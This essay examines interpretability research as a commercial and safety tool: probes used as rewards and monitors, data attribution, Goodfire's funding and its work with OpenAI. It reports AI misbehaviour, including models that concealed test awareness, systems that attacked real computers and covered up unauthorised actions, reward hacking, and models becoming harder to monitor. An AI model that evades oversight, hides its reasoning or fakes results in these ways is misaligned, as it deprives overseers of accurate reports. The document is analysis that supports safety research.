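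Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes beat other detectors on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler tools could also find the accidental patterns in the data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers admit that promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

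Smith and colleagues decided to set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being, while still keeping them as a tool. They were much more positive about linear probes, which they thought companies could already use to monitor their most advanced models cheaply. These studies treat linear probes as a simple baseline, which sparse autoencoders fail to beat, but probes are also an interpretability tool, and the most favourable commercial results rely on them.

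### Probes as a reward for accuracy

Language models often hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false. Developers could use reinforcement learning to discourage this, but they would have to check a huge number of claims, and running a model that searches the web for each one is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to check claims cheaply by using probes.

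The researchers started with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model that already works as a chatbot, and had it write long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and looked them up. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's activations and another to predict which claims Gemini would label false.

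When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a withdrawal or correction is good, and reinforcement learning rewards Gemma based on those estimates. Gemma's responses must also stay readable and on topic to earn the full reward. The procedure closely resembles RLHF, with Gemini's verdicts in place of human comparisons and the probes in place of the reward model.

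The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. To achieve this, it kept the probes running while the model wrote, generated 32 versions of each correction, and inserted the best one into the answer. Prasad and colleagues split the 58 points into three parts:

- 35 points came from inserting the corrections, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer.
- 13 points came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves.
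- 10 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

A company that released the retrained model without the probes would get only the last 10 points of the reduction. The original Gemma, without retraining but with the probes running and its corrections inserted, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so monitoring alone could provide more than half of the benefit.

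In use, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, though 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Gemma corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probes caught, properly withdrew 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

In one of the study's two comparisons with ordinary methods, the researchers asked Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used these ratings, instead of the probes, to choose among 256 attempts. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. Gemma's activations evidently held information about which corrections were good that was missing from its ratings.

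Prasad and colleagues also compared costs. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818 with probes. They estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The $3,818 excludes the cost of getting the Gemini verdicts used to train the probes, which a company would have to pay again for each new behaviour. The comparison also covers only price, and direct rewards from Gemini might have produced a more accurate model.

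The researchers used Gemini both to train the system and to grade the final results, so the 58% partly reflects how well the system learned to meet Gemini's standards. They checked Gemini's work by hand to limit this problem. They also checked that Gemma had not just become vague. Without inserted corrections, the retrained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, going from 69.2% to 67.2% on a broad test of knowledge and from 72.3% to 73.0% on school mathematics.

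Training on internal signals could weaken their use for auditing, a worry that Goodfire itself calls a real tension.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Companies also need to know why training goes wrong. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs of better and worse answers, more than anyone will read, and some of them train the model to behave in ways nobody intended.

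Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* directly tests whether probes can find the preference pairs responsible for a change in behaviour. During DPO training, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused before. Goodfire used a probe to flag the pairs behind the change, removed them and retrained the model. The harmful behaviour fell by 63%, with no loss of general performance. The probe did better than two alternatives, one that traces each pair's influence through the training gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the parameters) and one that has a language model judge the pairs. Once trained, the probe also cost a tenth as much as they did.

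Goodfire then kept the flagged pairs but swapped their labels, so the model learned to prefer the answers it had been learning to avoid. This reduced the behaviour by 78%. Many of the original labels were apparently wrong.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, presents a method for catching such problems before training by predicting which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress. In September, Ai2 (2026), which makes the Olmo models, described how Goodfire applied the method to Olmo 3. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to answer harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this increase to individual pairs of answers in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it.

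The method also found that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The example is silly, but no tester would have thought to look for this behaviour. Ordinary tests only cover behaviours that somebody has thought of, so a tool that finds unexpected ones has an advantage.

Ai2 gives no figures for how much Goodfire's changes to the data helped, and it has a reason to publicise the work, because it can present it as evidence for the value of releasing training data openly. *Where do LLM values come from*, a paper by researchers working on a similar problem, says that Goodfire's method relies on the feature labels of sparse autoencoders. This fits DeepMind's experience that sparse autoencoders were poor at detecting a known concept but helped people notice something unexpected in a dataset.

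Refusals may also be an unusually easy case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to remove various behaviours from Olmo 3 by filtering its supervised training examples. Many of the behaviours came back even when the model trained only on coding or only on reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that no small group of examples teaches these behaviours, and that the behaviours appear once training has pushed the model into acting as an assistant. Refusal was the main exception. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a small sample of the data, not preference training, so they don't contradict Goodfire's result, but they suggest that a company could not expect to fix most unwanted behaviour this way.

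### The cost of monitoring

Probes can also monitor a model while customers use it. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes very little extra computation. According to Goodfire's own figures from October 2026, checking a million exchanges costs about $185 with monitors that read activations, compared with about $200,000 for the conventional monitoring it used as a comparison.

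For a chatbot that handles 10 million exchanges a day, the activation monitors would cost $1,850 a day, or about $675,000 a year. The conventional method would cost $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is nearly 1,100 times as much.

But few companies would spend $730 million to check every exchange. They could instead spend the same $675,000 on conventional checks of a random sample, which would cover slightly less than one exchange in a thousand. If one exchange in 10,000 contained something seriously wrong, or 1,000 a day, the sample would include about one of them a day. The activation monitors would examine all 1,000, though how many they caught would depend on their accuracy.

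False alarms would use up part of the saving. If the monitors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, they would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. Rechecking everything flagged with the conventional monitor, at 20 cents each, would add about $20,000 a day and bring the yearly total to roughly $8 million. Checking everything conventionally would still cost about 90 times as much, but most of the $8 million would go to the conventional monitor. Prasad and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for training, in which an expensive checker takes over when a probe's result is uncertain.

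The 1% and the one in 10,000 are only illustrations, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in its price comparison. But the independent experiments make a large saving plausible. Smith and colleagues detected harmful requests nearly perfectly with a linear probe, and in AxBench a probe detected concepts at least as well as a language model did.

### Designs borrowed from interpretability

Interpretability could also improve products by inspiring better network designs. The usual examples are H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, and Hyena, which an overlapping group published in 2023. Transformers use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Other designs carry forward a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation, but at the time they were worse at language.

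Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found that transformers contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The H3 team used small artificial tasks that require this kind of recall to find weaknesses in designs that need less compute than transformers. Those designs were bad at recalling earlier tokens and at comparing tokens across a text, so the team built H3 to do both. Hyena's designers also used recall tasks to choose between designs.

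Both teams therefore took from interpretability mainly a way to test designs, and it was not entirely new. Researchers had tested networks on recall tasks since at least 2014. Induction heads gave the H3 team a good reason to think that recall mattered for language, but the team might have tried such tasks anyway.

Leading models have since adopted designs of this broad type. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model scored just below GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It combines attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state for each request. LMSYS (2026), which helped make the model run efficiently, credits this combination with making million-token texts affordable. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected a further-trained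 version to become the best open-weight model in the world.

Kimi K3 and H3 save memory in a similar way, but that doesn't mean Kimi K3 was derived from H3. Its fixed-size layers build on a method called the delta rule, which researchers had applied to language models by 2021, before H3 existed. If interpretability contributed to Kimi K3, it was probably by helping to sustain interest in such designs, and nobody has measured that effect.

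### How large the gains are, and of what kind

No experiment so far has shown an improvement comparable to the one from a base model to a chatbot, such as people's 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3. In a blind test by Prasad and colleagues, Gemini preferred the retrained Gemma's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of 0.04 points, compared with 1.7 for InstructGPT. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from a tie.

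This comparison is unfair to interpretability in some ways. Gemma was already a trained chatbot, so it had less room to improve than GPT-3 did. The researchers ran the test to check that they had not spoiled the model's style, and they left out the inserted corrections that accounted for most of the improvement. People comparing two answers side by side may also not notice that one contains fewer errors, but they could come to trust the more accurate chatbot over several months. RLHF's gain over supervised fine-tuning was also smaller, at 73%, though users notice a difference of that size quickly.

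The behavioural gains researchers have measured are narrower. Goodfire reduced hallucinations in one model and harmful compliance in another, while the rest of each model's performance stayed about the same. The second improvement largely undid damage from earlier training. This kind of work makes a product more reliable without giving it new abilities.

The largest differences are in cost. Probes were about 90 times cheaper than Gemini as a source of rewards and, by Goodfire's figures, over 1,000 times cheaper than conventional monitoring. These ratios cover only the cost of checking a model's output, which is one part of the cost of building and running a chatbot. Faster debugging is harder to value. It could save a company from a failed training run, but none of these studies measured how much time engineers saved.

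The negative results come from universities and Google DeepMind, whose team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Most of the positive results come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability. Nearly all the experiments used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Interpretability is most likely to have a larger effect by providing inexpensive rewards for training. Probes could supply judgements that are too expensive to collect today, such as whether each claim in a long report is true, much as reward models did for human preferences. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method on sycophancy and needlessly long answers and code. If it worked for many such qualities in the largest models, it would be a general way of training AI on tasks that nobody can check automatically, and its commercial effect could be much closer to that of RLHF. So far they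 have shown that it works for one kind of behaviour in one fairly small model.

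## The commercial record of interpretability

OpenAI sold RLHF only as part of its models, so nobody can separate what the method earned from everything else that made ChatGPT popular. Interpretability has a clearer commercial record because Goodfire sells it as a separate service. The large AI laboratories also pay for it by employing their own interpretability teams.

### Goodfire's investors and customers

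Goodfire was founded in 2024, according to Contrary Research. The company's first product, Ember, let programmers work over the internet with the internals of open models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire called it the first hosted service of its kind and had extended it to many other models by April 2025.

Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. Anthropic therefore owned part of a company whose tools could help Anthropic's competitors.

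In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and other investors included Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the round, describes two lines of business. The company helps developers find out what a model has learned, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. It also helps scientists extract knowledge from models that make predictions in fields such as biology.

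Goodfire's main scientific example is a model from the company Prima Mente, trained on epigenetic data (the chemical marks that affect how genes work). Goodfire studied the model's internals and identified what it describes as a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It is also working with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and the Mayo Clinic. This work is unlikely to speed up general-purpose AI much, since a new sign of Alzheimer's doesn't help anyone train a better language model. But it could pay for tools that Goodfire uses on language models.

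Goodfire also names Microsoft as a partner but does not say what Microsoft uses its technology for. The announcement gives no revenue figure, and a partner is not necessarily a paying customer. For instance, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in Olmo 3 using training data and tools that Ai2 makes openly available, so the project may have brought in publicity but no money.

During 2026 Goodfire prepared to work with bigger models and bigger companies. In February it described how to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. In April it launched a tool called Silico, and in May it announced a SOC 2 certification, which comes from a security audit that large companies often require of their suppliers.

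### Why laboratories employ their own teams

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave both safety and commercial reasons for the research. He hoped developers would eventually examine a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, much as doctors examine a patient with an MRI scan. He said he would bet on reaching that point within five to ten years. But he thought AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he wanted the work to move faster. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

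Amodei's commercial argument was partly a challenge to competitors. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers value explanations of decisions, and that companies that disliked this should invest in interpretability themselves. He was trying to use the rivalry between laboratories to get more safety research done. If this worked, the laboratories might also gain customers in fields such as mortgage lending and could spend the extra revenue on larger models.

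Later that year, Google DeepMind's team moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team wanted to choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking), focus on those that suit its skills, and test its progress with experiments. It had already set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders after disappointing tests on harmful prompts.

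A practical approach should produce more safety benefits in the near term, but it may also produce more tools that companies can use in products. For example, a detector for harmful requests that takes little compute to run makes a chatbot safer and has an obvious buyer, unlike a complete map of a small network.

Similarly, Anthropic researchers developed a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original. The second copy can't recover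 important information that the description omits, so the first learns to include more of it.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. But the descriptions read like plausible accounts of the model's thinking, and in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training continued. Because a plausible account can still be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

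Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its answers. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so Anthropic had reason to trust some good test results less. In a separate experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it.

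Anthropic also released the training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models. This makes it harder for Anthropic to keep an advantage over competitors, or for a company such as Goodfire to charge much for the basic method.

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed course partly because, in a series of incidents, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

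Another reason was that models may be getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning has been an easy substitute for interpretability, so if it becomes less informative, interpretability would become more valuable, both for safety and commercially.

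Anthropic now runs monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so Anthropic uses them to supplement its other checks. They fall well short of the reliable detection Amodei wanted by 2027, but they are more than the field could offer when he wrote.

### The dispute over Goodfire's business model

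When Goodfire raised its $150 million, it announced that it would put more effort into using interpretability to train models. Some people concerned about AI safety call this "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep interpretability as an independent test of whether a model is honest, and they fear that using it in training would make that test unreliable.

In early 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He didn't know whether it would be good to use internals to train the most advanced models, but he thought researchers needed to find out. He argued that every kind of training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he saw no basic reason to accept rewarding outputs but reject rewarding internal activity. Interpretability might also help with things hard to judge from outputs,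 such as whether a model did the right thing only because it detected that someone was watching.

Nanda worried more about training a model against a probe that developers keep updating than against a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, developers may be able to train a new probe that still works. Updating the probe during training puts the model under constant pressure to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. He also expected less damage from using these methods to improve, for example, a model's coding style than from using them to make it honest.

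One critic replied that companies would not wait for the answers. The critic expected a laboratory to use any method that seemed to stop bad behaviour unless someone had already shown that the method taught models to hide things. Nanda agreed that someone should do that research and thought people outside Goodfire could easily do it.

They also disagreed about how hard the methods would be to adopt. Nanda thought changing a leading laboratory's training system would be such a nuisance that laboratories would do it only for a major gain. When another participant asked why a laboratory couldn't just make a probe's score part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. A participant replied that the changes would take at most a few days. A close precedent from RLHF also came up in the discussion. A typical reward model is much like a probe, since it calculates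 its score from the activations in a network's last layer. Laboratories have therefore trained models against something similar for years, which suggests the practical obstacles are smaller than Nanda first thought.

If Goodfire planned to sell such methods to the leading laboratories, Nanda thought this would be a bad plan. In his view, the hard parts were getting a method to work on a laboratory's own systems and finding the right settings for its model, and Goodfire could do neither from outside. A laboratory might pay once for an idea, but it would learn enough from implementing it to continue without help. It would also refuse to pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the work, which he put at no more than about $25 million and probably far less. Goodfire would also have only about five possible customers.

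He suggested that companies adapting open models would be better customers, because there are many more of them and they have less expertise. He also said a laboratory might buy Goodfire mainly to hire its staff. He was fairly sure, from talking to people at Goodfire, that selling training methods to the leading laboratories wasn't the company's main plan. One critic was relieved, but added that they would see who the customers turned out to be.

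Another critic still couldn't see where more than $1.2 billion of future profits would come from if Goodfire did not help train the most advanced models. Nanda was somewhat puzzled too. He thought that reliable scientific discoveries might be lucrative, and that some investors would bet on an exciting field even without a clear business plan. Many of these investors seemed to have been impressed by Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic had steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

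Nanda's last explanation is plausible because a startup can be worth a lot even if it will probably fail. If investors think Goodfire has a 5% chance of becoming worth $25 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $1.25 billion, and the investors don't need to know which customers would provide the profits. The valuation was therefore weak evidence of a plan for training the most advanced models, though the critic's prediction could still be right.

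### OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. That summer, OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its staff were struggling to understand why. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks were about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, who argues that a network's individual neurons are mostly understandable.

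Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could do more good in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Its researchers will still work inside OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all specialise in evaluating AI systems.

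Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

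Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and it will publish two reports. Goodfire's main tasks, by contrast, are monitoring and debugging training runs and helping with alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

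### What November settled

The critics were right that Goodfire's customers would include a company building the most advanced models. Within about nine months of raising money at a $1.25 billion valuation, Goodfire had agreed to work on training runs at OpenAI. However, OpenAI's description of the job doesn't mention training models against probes, the practice the critics most feared. Researchers can monitor a training run without making the monitor part of the reward, though they could later use what they learn to design rewards.

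Nanda's estimate of $25 million and the possible price of more than $5 billion measure different things. He was estimating what a laboratory would pay for a method, whereas an acquisition would also have given OpenAI the staff, their future work and the power to keep both from competitors. The possible acquisition fits his suggestion that a laboratory might buy the company for its people, although he did not foresee the price.

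The work that OpenAI and Goodfire did agree on could easily cost less than $25 million. In a hypothetical project where Goodfire sent six people for four months and charged $1 million a year for each, OpenAI would pay $2 million. We can therefore infer little about what OpenAI would pay for a project from its interest in buying the company.

The security breaches also exposed a gap in Nanda's reasoning, because a company in trouble may not have time to rediscover a method. If recreating it would cost R and take T months, and each month without it costs the company m, the most the company should pay is

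P = R + T × m

Suppose R is Nanda's $25 million and the work would take six months. If each month without the method costs $2 million, the limit is $37 million. In an emergency where the company can't safely use its best systems until it understands what went wrong, each month might cost $100 million, which would raise the limit to $625 million. Nanda may have been right only about ordinary conditions.

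To judge whether this money accelerates AI, we need to know what the buyers use interpretability for.

| Buyer or partner | What it gets | Likely effect on AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente, Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic | Discoveries from scientific models, and better versions of those models | Mostly limited to science and medicine |
| Ai2 | The causes of unwanted behaviour in an open model | Small, mainly through better training data |
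| Anthropic's own team | Audits, monitoring and investigations of incidents | Indirect, if they help Anthropic release or use models sooner |
| OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Possibly direct, if they improve training or prevent failed runs |

Most of the known work on language models is for safety investigation, and OpenAI's interest grew while it was trying to explain security breaches. But the same work can also improve capabilities. One example is work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. A model that fakes its test results is a safety problem and is also bad at programming. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both safety and capabilities research, so a contract to debug training runs would probably pay for some of each.

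Safety investigations can also delay or speed up a model's release. OpenAI might delay a launch to fix a serious fault that Goodfire finds, but it might launch sooner if Goodfire finds the cause of a fault OpenAI already knows about.

### Comparing Goodfire with ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users in two months, and OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Goodfire has named a few partners and published no revenue figures, and most people who use a chatbot don't see its work.

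Competitors also learn different things from the two. In 2022 Google saw a popular product that threatened its search business. A company that sees OpenAI bring in Goodfire learns that OpenAI needs help understanding its own models, and would naturally respond by hiring interpretability researchers. Amodei had tried to encourage that kind of competition, which would do much less harm than a race to launch chatbots.

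The sums of money also differ greatly. Christiano guessed that an extra $10 billion of AI investment in one year would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. At the same rate, Goodfire's $150 million would bring it forward by less than three hours. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT, scaled down in the same way, gives about one or two days. Some of the $150 million is also going to medicine and basic science, and some might have gone to other AI companies if Goodfire had not raised it.

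Goodfire's valuation is a worse guide than the money it raised. The $1.25 billion figure is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares, not money the company received. If that figure includes the new investment, the investors bought 12% of the company for $150 million. The $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire would have gone to its shareholders. The deal would have moved some talented researchers to OpenAI, but it would not have paid for new data centres.

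A small budget, by contrast, can make a method look less important than it is. InstructGPT cost little to train compared with GPT-3, and judging RLHF's importance by that budget would have missed most of its commercial effect. A cheap interpretability method could likewise have a large effect if every major laboratory used it in training, even if Goodfire earned almost nothing from it.

Interpretability could also speed up AI development without reaching the public. Laboratories increasingly use AI to develop new models, and NPR describes an outside report that Anthropic has significantly accelerated its development this way. A laboratory that can reliably detect misbehaviour may let its AI agents do more research with less supervision. That would make the agents safer to use, but it could also shorten timelines more than a popular chatbot would, because the agents would work directly on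 the next model.

OpenAI could get better evidence by comparing training runs with and without Goodfire's tools and recording whether it finished sooner, abandoned fewer runs or gave its agents more freedom. It would also need to test cheaper methods, such as having another model read the training logs, to find out how much of the difference was due to interpretability.
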